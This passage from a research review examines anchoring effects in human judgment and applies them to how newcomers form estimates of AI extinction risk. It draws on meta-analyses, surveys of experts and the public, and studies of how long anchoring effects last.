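The metastudy's results fit selective accessibility less well than they fit two other explanations: insufficient adjustment, and the idea that people rely on an anchor when their own sense of the answer is vague. Harris, Blower and colleagues had already reported in 2019 that they could not replicate a key result supporting selective accessibility. But selective accessibility still explains some experiments that insufficient adjustment can't, so the disagreement remains open.

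The evidence on whether knowledge reduces anchoring seems contradictory. People in the metastudy who felt they knew more showed less anchoring, and *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, also lists knowledge as one of the things that reduce it. But familiarity made no difference in Plous's surveys, and Chapman and Johnson found that people who had just listed facts about their health showed more anchoring.

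These results may differ because people had different kinds of knowledge. Someone who knows roughly how high Mount Everest is doesn't need an anchor, but someone who has read ten books about nuclear strategy still doesn't know the probability of a nuclear war, because nobody does. Nobody knows P(doom) either, so reading more about AI may protect newcomers less against anchoring than knowledge protects people in trivia experiments.

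### Absurd and extreme numbers

In 1984, Quattrone and colleagues asked people whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, whether the average college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53, and whether the Beatles had more or fewer than 100,025 top-ten records. These absurd anchors shifted estimates as much as plausible ones did. The researchers concluded that the effect grows as the anchor gets further from the estimate people would otherwise have given, then levels off.

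Strack and Mussweiler got a similar result when they asked for the year of Einstein's first visit to the United States. Anchors of 1215 and 1992 pulled estimates as strongly as 1905 and 1939 did. Yudkowsky, whose own p(doom) is now one of the most extreme in circulation, described that experiment in an essay also called *Anchoring and Adjustment*. He told readers to "watch out for exploiters" of the effect.

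The best data on extreme probabilities come from *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott, 2025). In July 2024, the researchers asked 1,012 people in Israel whether the likelihood of a recession in the coming quarter was higher or lower than a given number, which was 5% for one group and 40% for the other. Each person then gave their own estimate on a slider. The two groups' averages differed by only 3.5 percentage points. Israelis were unusually pessimistic about the economy that summer, and both anchors were below the average answer. When the researchers repeated the experiment on 1,257 new people with anchors of 10% and 80%, the averages differed by 16 points.

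Dividing these gaps by the gaps between the anchors gives a version of the anchoring index that uses means instead of medians:

anchors of 5% and 40%: 3.49 / 35 ≈ 0.10

anchors of 10% and 80%: 16.09 / 70 ≈ 0.23

Both are well below the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune experiment. Even within one topic, the index more than doubled when the researchers used different anchors, so multiplying a single index by the distance between two p(doom) figures is unlikely to reliably predict the difference in people's estimates.

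In September 2024 the researchers gave another 1,030 people one of 51 anchors, spaced evenly from 0% to 100%. Every anchor from 0% to 40% led to an average estimate of about 43%. The average rose steeply for anchors between 40% and 55%, rose again more gently between 80% and 90%, and stayed level from there to 100%. Across all anchors, the average ranged only from about 42% to 63%.

If p(doom) works the same way, it hardly matters whether a newcomer first considers Yudkowsky's 95% or Yampolskiy's 99.9%, because both would be on the upper plateau. Numbers close to what the newcomer already believes would make the most difference. For the recession, those were around 50%. Newcomers may start with a much lower p(doom), so the steep part of the curve might lie among the ordinary expert figures of 5%, 10% and 25%. Nobody has plotted this curve for AI, and it could look quite different because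 so many people begin near zero and have almost no room to go lower.

### Whose number it is

A p(doom) usually comes from someone with a reputation, whereas nobody stands behind the claim that San Francisco might be 558 degrees. Courtroom numbers are a closer comparison because someone usually stands behind them too. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. The second figure is probably larger because those studies compare high anchors with low ones, which adds the two effects together. There were some signs of publication bias here too.

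Much of the work on criminal sentences comes from Birte Englich and colleagues. Their participants, who included professional judges, chose longer prison terms when a prosecutor suggested a longer one. Suggestions without authority behind them also had an effect. Participants followed those from a journalist and even a computer science student, and they moved towards a prosecutor's demand even when they knew it had been generated at random.

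An anchor's authority and relevance may still strengthen its effect. Bystranowski and colleagues found preliminary evidence that an anchor's legal relevance matters. This is consistent with the weaker effects that Schley and Weingarten found for random numbers and the metastudy found for less diagnostic ones. An expert's p(doom) should therefore shift estimates more than a random number would, though part of that shift would be reasonable learning.

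Damages claims show one way to tell the two apart. Jurors tend to award more money when an injured person demands more, even on the same evidence. When Chapman and Bornstein raised the demand in a 1996 experiment, jurors awarded more but did not think the person had suffered more. So the higher awards cannot be explained by jurors taking a larger demand as a sign of more serious harm. An experimenter could run the same check on newcomers by asking for their p(doom) and how likely they think each step towards a catastrophe is.

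Some researchers report a boomerang effect, in which an absurdly high demand makes the plaintiff less credible and leads to a lower award than a moderate demand would. Others, including Chapman and Bornstein, found that awards kept moving towards the demand even when it was extreme. The studies don't show which result is more common.

This uncertainty is important for p(doom) because the absurd anchors in the trivia experiments had no speaker whose credibility could suffer, so they could not backfire as an extreme p(doom) might. A newcomer who hears "99.999999%" may decide that the speaker is a crank and become less worried than if they had heard nothing. They might take a figure of 30% from the same person seriously.

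### Experts and individuals

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested estate agents in a 1987 experiment that Plous describes. Dozens of agents each visited one of two houses in Tucson, Arizona. They had twenty minutes to look around and a ten-page packet with all the information an agent would normally use, including recent sales nearby. The packets were identical except for the listing price. The agents gave these average answers for a house officially appraised at $135,000:

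| Listing price in the packet | Agents' estimate of the appraised value | Lowest offer they would accept as the seller |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $123,818 |

The average estimate rose by $14,550 between the lowest and highest listing prices, nearly half of the $30,000 difference. Most of that rise came with the first $10,000 increase in listing price, to $129,900, and the next $20,000 added less than $2,000. Only dozens of agents were spread over two houses and four prices, so each average depends on a few people and the exact pattern may be due to chance.

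A listing price is also a real clue to what a house is worth, so agents had some reason to consider it. It is more troubling that only about one in ten mentioned it when the researchers asked for their top three considerations. Some may not have wanted to admit using it, but Plous thinks many were unaware that it had influenced them. If so, there is little point in asking newcomers whether the first p(doom) they heard affected them.

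There is little other evidence on professionals. Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, reviewed experiments on simulated negotiations and, according to Bystranowski and colleagues, found a large correlation of 0.5 between anchors and outcomes. The effect was smaller among professional negotiators, but the difference was not statistically significant. Röseler and colleagues planned to compare experts with lay people but couldn't, because none of the data sets they found contained estimates by experts.

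There is no obvious reason to expect AI researchers to be harder to anchor than estate agents. Unlike estate agents and negotiators, who find out how their deals turn out, they never learn whether their p(doom) was right. The figures that experts heard first may have influenced the ones that reach newcomers.

Psychologists have tried for years to link anchoring to intelligence, narcissism and other traits, which could help identify the newcomers most at risk. Röseler and colleagues show why the results keep contradicting each other. Using 41 studies with 9,825 participants, each of whom had answered at least two anchoring questions, they checked whether people who stuck close to the anchor on one question also did so on the others. The average correlation between questions was only 0.126, and researchers usually want at least 0.3.

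The standard formula for the reliability of a test with k questions and an average correlation of r shows how little such a score tells us about one person:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For six questions, the typical number in these studies, this gives a reliability of 0.756 / 1.63, or about 0.46. Reaching 0.7, a common minimum, would take 17 questions. In the few studies with high correlations, the people who seemed easy to anchor were mostly people who gave high numbers whatever the question was.

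So nobody can use these tests to reliably tell whether a particular newcomer is easily anchored. Röseler and colleagues leave open several explanations. Anchoring may affect everyone about equally, a person's susceptibility may change from moment to moment, or the trait may not exist.

Researchers can reliably measure one related habit. In advice-taking experiments, people make their own estimate, see somebody else's, and then revise. How far a person moves towards the advice is fairly consistent from one question to the next. These experiments fit a newcomer who already has a p(doom) of 5% when they hear Hinton's number, but not one who has no estimate yet. Röseler and colleagues excluded them because a person's first answer may itself act as an anchor.

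### From arbitrary numbers to a public figure's number

Most of the anchors in these experiments were arbitrary numbers presented without argument, and they influenced answers that people gave moments later. A podcast guest's p(doom), by contrast, is backed by reasons and the guest's reputation and evokes some fear, and the listener may not state an estimate for weeks.

The recession experiments allow a rough comparison between a bare number and an expert's number. They copied an earlier study by Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart, who had shown Americans real expert predictions of either a 5% or a 35% chance of recession. People who saw the 35% prediction became more pessimistic about unemployment and their own household's finances, whether they answered in percentages or chose from phrases such as "somewhat worse off".

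Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues reproduced only part of this result when they replaced the experts with bare anchors of 10% and 80%. The shift in people's recession estimates carried over to their unemployment estimates in percentages, but their answers in words did not shift in the expected direction. The researchers suggest that the influence of the expert source, or the change of country and year, may explain the difference.

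If the source is the reason, a p(doom) from a respected scientist might change how worried newcomers are, while a number without a source might only change the percentage they name. Scale distortion also predicts a similar pattern, but the researchers reject that theory, partly because a smaller effect remained about nine days later.

Fear is the hardest of these differences to assess. Plous's respondents had good reason to be afraid, and their level of concern made no significant difference to how strongly the number pulled their estimates. But he measured the worry people already had, and did not try to frighten them as he gave them a number. A vivid description of human extinction may frighten people just as they hear one.

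Newcomers also usually hear other numbers soon after the first. Orr and Guthrie found smaller anchoring effects in negotiations where other numbers were present, though again the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, a newcomer who reads five experts' figures in one article should be harder to anchor than one who reads a single figure.

People who have evidence to weigh do not always favour what they heard first. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study* describes a preregistered test in which students and academics combined the result of a small first study with that of a larger one that contradicted it. Both groups gave more weight to the last result, though the researchers had expected the first to dominate, because a failed replication damaged participants' trust in an effect more than a failed first experiment did. A newcomer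 who hears a detailed rebuttal of the podcast guest might likewise end up closer to the critic's number than to the guest's.

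## Surveys in which the question changes the extinction estimate

In the experiments on nuclear war and recessions, people's estimates moved towards a probability that researchers named. Changing the elicitation format, the form in which people give their answer, can also move estimates of human extinction, even when nobody names a probability of extinction.

### Two answers from the same people

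The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest known shift of this kind. Alongside its 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters, it asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

When the institute asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both answers fell between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%). Karger first thought that the institute could have asked random people on the internet instead of specialists.

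The institute then went back to the same graduates and showed them a list of ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over a lifetime (about 1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (about 1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of each catastrophe. Their median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

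Dividing the first answers by the second gives the size of the drop:

extinction from any cause: 0.05 ÷ (1 / 15,000,000) = 750,000

extinction caused by AI: 0.02 ÷ (1 / 30,000,000) = 600,000

The two AI answers can't both reflect what the typical graduate believes. A 2% chance is 6,000 times the lifetime risk of death by lightning given in the institute's list, while 1 in 30 million is a hundredth of that risk. With a world population of eight billion, the first answer implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270.

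The estimate for AI fell by only two percentage points, though. The anchoring index subtracts one estimate from another, so this change would barely affect it. An experiment on p(doom) that reported only percentage points could miss a shift that would greatly change a cost-benefit analysis.

### Two changes at once

In an online discussion of the tournament, one critic took the drop as very strong evidence of anchoring. It may well be, but the institute changed two things together. The second question had a different format and also came with a list of mostly unfamiliar, tiny probabilities. Four groups would be needed to separate the two, and the institute has data for only two of the combinations:

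| Format of the answer | Without examples | With examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% (any cause), 2% (AI) | no data |
| "1 in X" | no data | 1 in 15 million (any cause), 1 in 30 million (AI) |

If researchers assigned people to the four groups at random, and those who saw the examples but answered in percentages gave a median of 0.001% for extinction from any cause, the examples would have cut the estimate by a factor of 5,000 and the format by a further factor of 150. The group that answered "1 in X" without examples would show whether the format has the same effect on its own. Random assignment would also remove the effect of question order, since the graduates answered the second question after the first. Someone who gets the same question again, this time with a list of rare events, may conclude that their first answer was too high.

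Some evidence suggests that the format itself matters. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than the equivalent "1 in 20". If "1 in X" sounds more alarming, people can express the same worry with a smaller probability, so their estimates should fall when the question switches to that format. That research concerns how people react to risks they read about, and it doesn't show that the effect could be anywhere near a factor of 600,000.

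One participant in the online discussion pointed out that people usually use percentages for events with chances between 5% and 95%, such as election victories, and odds like "one in a million" for lottery wins. Percentages are also awkward for very small chances, since 1 in 30 million is about 0.0000033%.

But the graduates did give small numbers when answering in percentages. Their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.001%, so the awkwardness of decimals can't be the whole reason they said 2% for 2100.

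The examples may have anchored people on tiny numbers, or they may have taught people how small a probability can be. Karger thinks many people who name a low probability don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. Learning the risk from lightning gives them a good reason to revise an estimate, unlike seeing an arbitrary number on a wheel.

Changing the list would help to show whether people anchored on its numbers or learned from it what small probabilities mean. If they had learned, removing one rare event should make little difference to their answers. In a follow-up, the institute cut the lowest probabilities, and Karger says that several people simply chose the lowest number left. Anchoring predicts this, but he suggests that they may instead have used the bottom of the list to say that the risk was very low, much as someone ticks "strongly disagree" on a questionnaire. He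 gave no medians for this follow-up, so it's unclear how much of the original drop came from the list.

A participant in the online discussion proposed a sharper test. One group would see rare events, such as death by lightning, written as percentages. The other would see "1 in X" figures for much more common events, such as rolling a five on a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). The first group should give lower estimates if the examples matter more than the format, and the second group should if the format matters more.

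The closest published experiments concern ordinary hazards. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015) reports three studies in which people estimated the likelihood of rare harms in formats such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some participants also saw comparison risks or a risk ladder, which shows the likelihoods of other hazards. The format strongly affected the estimates, and neither the comparison risks nor the ladder reduced this effect.

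The comparison risks themselves tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events and had less effect on estimates of more common ones. By analogy, the format and the examples probably both contributed to the institute's result, though these experiments don't show how much each contributed.

These surveys also don't show that 1 in 30 million is the better answer. Researchers know roughly how often ordinary hazards kill people, so they can tell when an estimate of those deaths has become more accurate. Nobody has a comparable figure for extinction by AI. A list of rare events would push estimates down whether the true risk was 1 in a billion or 1 in 3.

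### Whether expert estimates have the same problem

The critic worried mainly about the experts' median estimates, which people often cite as a reason to take AI risk seriously. The experts gave these estimates as percentages, and the critic wondered whether the figure people now cite might be something like 1 in 50,000 if the institute had asked for "1 in X" instead.

An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, which had not spent much time on this part of the design. The employee expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most experts had already formed views on the risks and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the educated public.

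The critic agreed about the direction but thought that a smaller effect could still be enormous. Suppose that changing the format lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000:

superforecasters: 0.38% ÷ 1,000 = 0.00038%, or about 1 in 263,000

experts: 3% ÷ 10,000 = 0.0003%, or about 1 in 333,000

The two groups would then nearly agree, and both would rate extinction by AI about as likely as death by lightning. The critic chose these factors only to illustrate the point. As of September 2024, the institute had not asked either group the "1 in X" question.

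The tournament's published data give the employee some support. The superforecasters answered in percentages, yet their highest estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest, even excluding answers of exactly zero. The AI experts' answers for 2100 mostly lay between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but their answers for 2030 spanned a factor of about 10 billion. Both groups could give tiny percentages when they thought an event was that unlikely, so a percentage question doesn't confine experts to numbers between 1 and 99, although it may still pull some of them upwards.

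The form of a question can affect experts' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers a 2016 survey of AI researchers, describes two ways of asking when a milestone will arrive. Some questions fixed the probability and asked for a year, such as the year by which the chance would reach 50%. Others fixed the number of years and asked for the probability, such as the chance within 25 years.

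A researcher who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening within 25 years should answer "25 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 25 years. In the survey, however, the form of the question affected the answers to every prediction question. To get a single forecast, the survey team averaged the two sets of answers, a practical choice that did not establish which set was right.

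The AI Impacts surveys have varied the wording of their questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment, but are not known to have tried a "1 in X" format. In the 2023 survey, the wording made only a modest difference. For example, adding a 100-year limit lowered the mean estimate by less than two percentage points.

Some of these differences in estimates are reasonable. A catastrophe within 100 years is a narrower event than one at any time, so a lower estimate makes sense. The other wordings also specified different outcomes and conditions. These results don't show how the same researchers would answer in a different format.

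### What the tournament's participants had already seen

Earlier numbers could also have shaped the expert estimates that newcomers now hear. The institute gave the tournament's participants background information on each topic, including earlier expert estimates where any existed, so those who read it before forecasting had already seen other people's numbers.

The same estimates also came up in the debates. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk from AI over the next century at about 10%. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

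In the private forecasts at the beginning of the tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 0.5% for extinction by AI before 2100 and AI experts gave 6%. The medians should have been close together if everyone had moved close to the same earlier figures, so participants clearly had other reasons for their answers or gave the earlier estimates very different weights. The data can't show whether those estimates moved either median, because there was no comparison group that never saw them. The later debates can't settle this either, since they changed few minds.

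### Answers in words

Pollsters can ask for likelihoods in words instead of numbers, but then the choice of words matters. In a 2023 YouGov poll that set no time limit, 44% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 70% thought so about nuclear war. In the institute's percentage survey, the median estimate was 2% by 2100 for each cause.

In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities also asked the public to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, and 42% chose nuclear war while 4% chose AI. So nuclear war came well ahead when people rated each risk in words or picked one from a list, but tied with AI when they gave percentages. Rounding may explain some of this difference, because people who consider nuclear war the greater threat can still write 2% for both. The surveys also differed in their samples and time limits.

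The word "extinction" may mean different things to the person asking and the person answering. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. With a population of eight billion, more than 99.9999% of people would have to die. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, suspects that many forecasters had in mind a disaster that kills between 99% and 99.99% of people, which would leave at least 800,000 alive. He proposes asking about intermediate death tolls and splitting extinction into steps, which he expects would produce much lower estimates, though a list of steps could also influence people's answers.

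### The search for a better question

Morris sets out the institute's plans to study this problem by testing whether top forecasters contradict themselves when they compare very small probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answers. The institute also plans to give people a comparison value, such as the risk from lightning, and ask whether their own estimate is higher or lower.

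Asking people to compare extinction risk with another probability is almost exactly how psychologists produced anchoring with the wheel of fortune. A comparison with lightning, at 1 in 300,000, might help people understand the scale, but it could also pull their estimates towards that number. Giving different people different comparison values would show how large this effect is.

In a comment on the same post, Stan Pinsent suggests instead asking people to choose a broad range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. The researcher would also show people what their answers imply and let them revise those answers. For example, if someone put the risk from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%, the researcher would point out that natural pandemics made up 80% of the total biological risk.

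It is hard to ask about a small probability without suggesting an answer. Karger asked his interviewer to guess how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and offered four options ranging from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. A listener can infer a rough range for the answer from those options alone.

Questions about causes of death are useful for testing different ways of asking because researchers can check the answers. In September 2024, Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that used such questions. Some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate forecasts than others, but the team had data from only a few hundred people, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold.

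The institute also surveys LEAP, its panel of experts who forecast AI progress. In late 2025, one of the LEAP report's authors said that these surveys included tests of framing and that the institute would share more about them. There are no known published results from these tests or from the experiment on low probabilities.

The same author objected to using the 750,000-fold drop as evidence about survey questions in general. The author thinks it reflects a difficulty specific to measuring very low probabilities, separate from the effects of phrasing. The objection is reasonable, since an estimate of 50% could fall that far only if the person decided the chance was almost zero. But many newcomers' estimates of AI doom may start near zero, where the difficulty is greatest.

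### Whether newcomers have an estimate to displace

Many of the graduates probably worked out a number only when the institute asked for one, using whatever the question offered as a guide. If they had already settled on an estimate such as 2%, a new format and a list of rare events should not have led them to say 1 in 30 million. Their answers cast doubt on how discussions of anchoring often describe newcomers, as people who already have an estimate that a podcast guest's 95% then raises.

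Morris describes a more general pattern that fits this explanation. People usually ignore very unlikely events and treat their probability as zero, but they tend to give such events too much weight when asked to think about them. A person who has never considered extinction by AI may therefore have no probability in mind until a friend asks for one, and the question can make the risk seem larger.

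The graduates may still have had a stable belief. Someone without a clear sense of either number could express "It could happen, but it's very unlikely" as 2% or as 1 in 30 million. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a *New York Times* podcast for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. As Karger recalls, she said she had to be an optimist and then answered about 15%. She apparently meant this as reassurance, although many people in the field would find 15% alarming.

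If this is common, many newcomers have no number in mind when they first hear a p(doom), and that p(doom) can give them a scale for a belief they already have. Someone who thinks of the risk as low might say 15% after hearing that pessimists say 95%, or 0.001% after hearing that LeCun says less than 0.01%, without feeling any more or less worried. This resembles scale distortion, but it need not fade after someone hears a few unrelated percentages, such as those in weather forecasts, because those percentages don't show what counts as a low chance of extinction.

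Nobody has directly tested whether people's estimates are unsettled. The institute's survey compared medians across formats, but it did not measure how much the graduates already knew about AI or how confident they were in their first answers. Some of them may have had firm estimates that barely changed. Researchers could check this simply by asking people the same percentage question twice, a few weeks apart, with no list in between. If each person's two answers still differed widely, the case for unsettled estimates would be much stronger.

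An experiment on first numbers would also have to account for the answer format. Asking for a percentage may steer even a control group that hears no p(doom) towards familiar figures such as 1%, 5% or 10%. Researchers could ask half of each group for a percentage and half for "1 in X", then ask everyone whether extinction by AI is more or less likely than a few ordinary events. If hearing a p(doom) of 95% raised only the percentage answers, people would have learned how others use the scale. If it also changed how they ranked AI extinction against the other events, the number would have affected their beliefs about the risk.

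## Studies of how long a first number lasts

A newcomer who hears a podcast guest put p(doom) at 95% may not form their own estimate until a friend asks for one. The guest's number might influence their answer if the friend asks that evening, but make no difference a month later. Most anchoring experiments can't show whether the influence lasts that long, because participants give their estimates within minutes of considering the anchor.

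Suppose the newcomer says 60% on the evening of the podcast and 60% again two months later. The guest's number may still be influencing them, or they may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent. A stable estimate also doesn't show that the newcomer would keep it if challenged. Someone who hears nothing more about AI could keep an estimate for months and drop it as soon as somebody argued against it.

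To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to vary the delay, whether people state an estimate at the start, and what they hear in between.

### One week after the anchor

In *The durability of anchoring effects*, Mussweiler (2001) compared people who answered general-knowledge questions soon after considering an anchor with people who answered a week later. The anchor's effect was still significant after a week, and Mussweiler found no sign that it had shrunk. Blankenship and colleagues also found an effect after a week, but it was smaller than the immediate one.

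These results are closer than they look. In both studies the anchor still influenced people after a week, and the disagreement is only about whether the effect had shrunk. Shrinkage is much harder to detect than the effect itself. Suppose that 100 people, half with a high anchor and half with a low one, are enough to detect an anchoring effect. To detect just as reliably that the effect has halved a week later, researchers who use separate groups for each delay would need:

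half the difference to detect: 4 times as many people

sampling error in both effects instead of one: 2 times as many again

people at each delay: 100 × 4 × 2 = 800, or 1,600 in total

Studies with far fewer people could easily reach opposite conclusions about decay by chance.

In *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, Killingsworth and Izbiky showed 176 people inflated or deflated figures for melting glaciers, then asked for an estimate either immediately or after a three-minute comedy video. The delay made no significant difference, but they calculated that they would have needed 1,844 people to detect a difference as small as the one they observed. A three-minute delay is also too short to show much about what a newcomer would estimate a month later.

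The disagreement between Mussweiler and Blankenship's team might also come from how hard participants were thinking. Blankenship's team put some participants under cognitive load while they considered the anchor and let others concentrate. Anchoring occurred in both groups, but it lasted longer in those who could concentrate, and they also drew more on what they already knew about the subject. If half of a sample were under load and lost the effect within a week, while the other half kept all of it, the average effect would halve. Under the same assumptions, a study in which everyone could concentrate would find no decay.

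This result complicates the anchoring metastudy's finding that cognitive load strengthens the immediate effect. A newcomer who half-listens to the podcast while driving may give a higher p(doom) that evening than one who listens carefully, but a lower one a week later. Researchers who measured only the immediate answers would wrongly conclude that the distracted listener was influenced more.

The recession experiments by Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues are closer to estimating p(doom), because people estimated the probability of a future event. After the experiment with anchors of 10% and 80%, the researchers asked participants the same questions again without anchors. Of the 1,257 participants, 895 answered, on average 8.8 days after the first session. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates had shrunk from 16.1 percentage points to 4.7. The published test statistic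 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 8 points, so the effect had probably not vanished, but its remaining size is uncertain.

The same people also estimated how much an average household gives to charity in a year, after considering either 120 or 12,000 shekels. Typical estimates in the high-anchor group were about 6.8 times those in the low-anchor group at first, and about 2.1 times after the delay.

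Concentration can't be the whole explanation for the decay, since these participants had no extra mental task and most of the effect still disappeared. Another week of economic news may have helped the effect fade for the recession question. Everyone had typed in an estimate during the first session, so some of the remaining effect could come from people repeating their earlier answers.

### Prices after two months

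Yoon and Fong, in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments* (2019), followed people for longer and dealt with repetition directly, asking what they would pay for ordinary goods. In their first main study, students drew a random number between 0 and 99 and said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of six items, including a cordless mouse, a humidifier and a restaurant dinner. The students then named the most they would pay for each.

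The students had a reason to answer honestly, because each had a 5% chance that the researchers would carry out one of their decisions with real money. If that decision was about the most they would pay for an item, the researchers drew a price at random, and the student bought the item at that price if it was below the amount they had named. A student could overpay by naming too high an amount or miss a bargain by naming too low an amount.

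All 150 students who completed the study returned after a week, though only some named prices again then. Half of the groups had their final session four weeks after the start, and the others had theirs after eight weeks. At the start, each extra dollar in the random number raised the amount students would pay by 24 cents. In the final session, it still raised the amount by 12 cents on average. The effect was no smaller at eight weeks (14 cents) than at four (about 10 cents), and chance could easily explain the difference.

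Because these slopes measure much the same thing as the anchoring index, they allow a comparison with the recession result:

| Study | What people judged | Effect per unit of anchor, immediately | Effect later | Delay | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues | chance of a recession | 0.23 | 0.07 | 9 days on average | 29% |
| Yoon and Fong, study 1 | price they would pay | 0.24 | 0.12 | 4 or 8 weeks | 50% |
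| Yoon and Fong, study 2 | price they would pay | 0.31 | 0.12 | 1 week | 39% |
| Yoon and Fong, study 3 | price they would pay | 0.33 | 0.14 | 1 week | 42% |

If the same shares of the effect lasted for p(doom), a first number that raised a newcomer's estimate by 20 percentage points would still raise it by about 6 to 10 points after a week or more. This range is extrapolated from studies of prices and recessions, and it doesn't include the statistical uncertainty in each result.

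The effect decayed steeply at first and then levelled off. If the 24 cents had kept halving every week, less than a tenth of a cent would have remained after eight weeks. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues saw a similar pattern over a shorter time. People who answered 10 to 14 days after the anchor showed about the same effect as those who answered after 5 to 9 days. A newcomer's estimate might therefore change a lot in the week after a podcast and very little in the following two months.

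Yoon and Fong think the immediate effect may combine a temporary distortion with a lasting change in how people value the item. If so, about half of the original 24 cents was temporary. Scale distortion could explain the temporary part, but not why a random number would still matter two months later.

Dropouts are a weakness in all these studies. In Yoon and Fong's pilot study, only 55 of 141 students took part in a third session two to five months after the first. The 55 who returned had shown slightly stronger anchoring from the start, so they were not quite typical. Study 1 had fewer dropouts (44 of 194 people) because the sessions were scheduled in advance.

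### Repeating an earlier answer

Yoon and Fong's second study, run online, tested whether people simply repeat their earlier answers. The first two sessions were completed by 628 people. Everybody said whether they would buy each item at a random price. Half also named the most they would pay. The other half didn't name an amount until a week later, so they had no earlier figure of their own to copy.

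After a week, the random price had almost the same effect on both groups, roughly 12 cents per dollar. The people who had named no amount returned a week later, and the effect on them hadn't weakened significantly. Mussweiler's one-week effect also didn't depend on whether people had given a number at the start. So a newcomer could hear a p(doom) without stating their own, and it could still change the estimate they give a week later.

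Participants could still have wanted to stay consistent with their original yes or no. To check, Yoon and Fong compared people whose later prices agreed with that answer to people whose prices contradicted it. The effect was, if anything, stronger among those who contradicted themselves. But the comparison doesn't help much, because selecting these people produces a link between high anchors and high prices even if the anchor had no influence. Someone who refuses to pay $80 and later names $90 counts as inconsistent, and so does someone who agrees to pay $10 and later names $5.

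People don't seem to need to remember the anchor for it to affect them. At the end of the first study, 41 students recalled their random number correctly and 105 did not, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. In the second study, some people received a new random price for every item, which made the prices harder to remember, but the effect lasted just as well. A p(doom) that a newcomer heard from a podcast guest could therefore still affect their own estimate after they have forgotten both the number and the podcast.

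### Low numbers and high numbers

Yoon and Fong's third study included a group with no anchor, so it could test whether high and low numbers last equally well. Right after considering a low price, people would pay $18.47 less than the group without an anchor, and after a high price they would pay $5.27 more. A week later, the low-price group would still pay $13.30 less than the group without an anchor, while the high-price group would pay about the same as it.

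Both groups' prices moved back by a little over $5 in that week. The high anchor had raised prices by only about that much, so none of its effect remained, whereas the low anchor had a much larger initial effect. Applied to p(doom), this suggests that a low first number like LeCun's might have a longer-lasting effect than a high one like Yudkowsky's, but the high anchor's effect may have faded completely only because it was smaller to begin with.

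The direction could also reverse for AI. Shoppers know roughly what a toaster oven costs, and a price of $90 looks worse each time they see a cheaper one. People new to AI risk have no similar experience to help them judge a probability of human extinction. If they start near zero, only a high p(doom) can shift their estimate much.

### Contrary information

None of the participants in these delay studies heard an argument against the anchor. Blankenship and colleagues did include later attempts at social influence. People who had been free to think about the anchor resisted these attempts better than people who had been under cognitive load, as the attitude-change account predicts.

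Such resistance can be reasonable, because someone who has thought about an argument may know a good reply to the objection. In the anchoring experiments, however, people began their thinking from an arbitrary number, so their extra confidence came partly from facts they recalled because of it.

People's existing beliefs may affect which later numbers they accept. *Attitudinal Effects on Numerical Anchoring* (Pentz, 2014) describes earlier data from Duane Wegener's laboratory at Ohio State University, in which a high figure for civilian deaths in Iraq influenced opponents of the war more than its supporters. By analogy, a newcomer who already distrusts technology companies might accept a 95% p(doom) more readily than a later, reassuring figure.

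The opponents of the war may also have known more about civilian deaths, so their attitude might not be the cause. Pentz tried to separate attitudes from knowledge by flashing brand names too briefly for people to notice, a method that had made other participants like the brands slightly more. He then asked people to estimate the prices of branded objects after high or low anchors. The anchors affected the estimates, but whether they matched the attitude he had tried to create made no difference in either experiment. The flashed names also had no detectable effect on the price estimates, so he may not have changed people's attitudes enough to test the idea.

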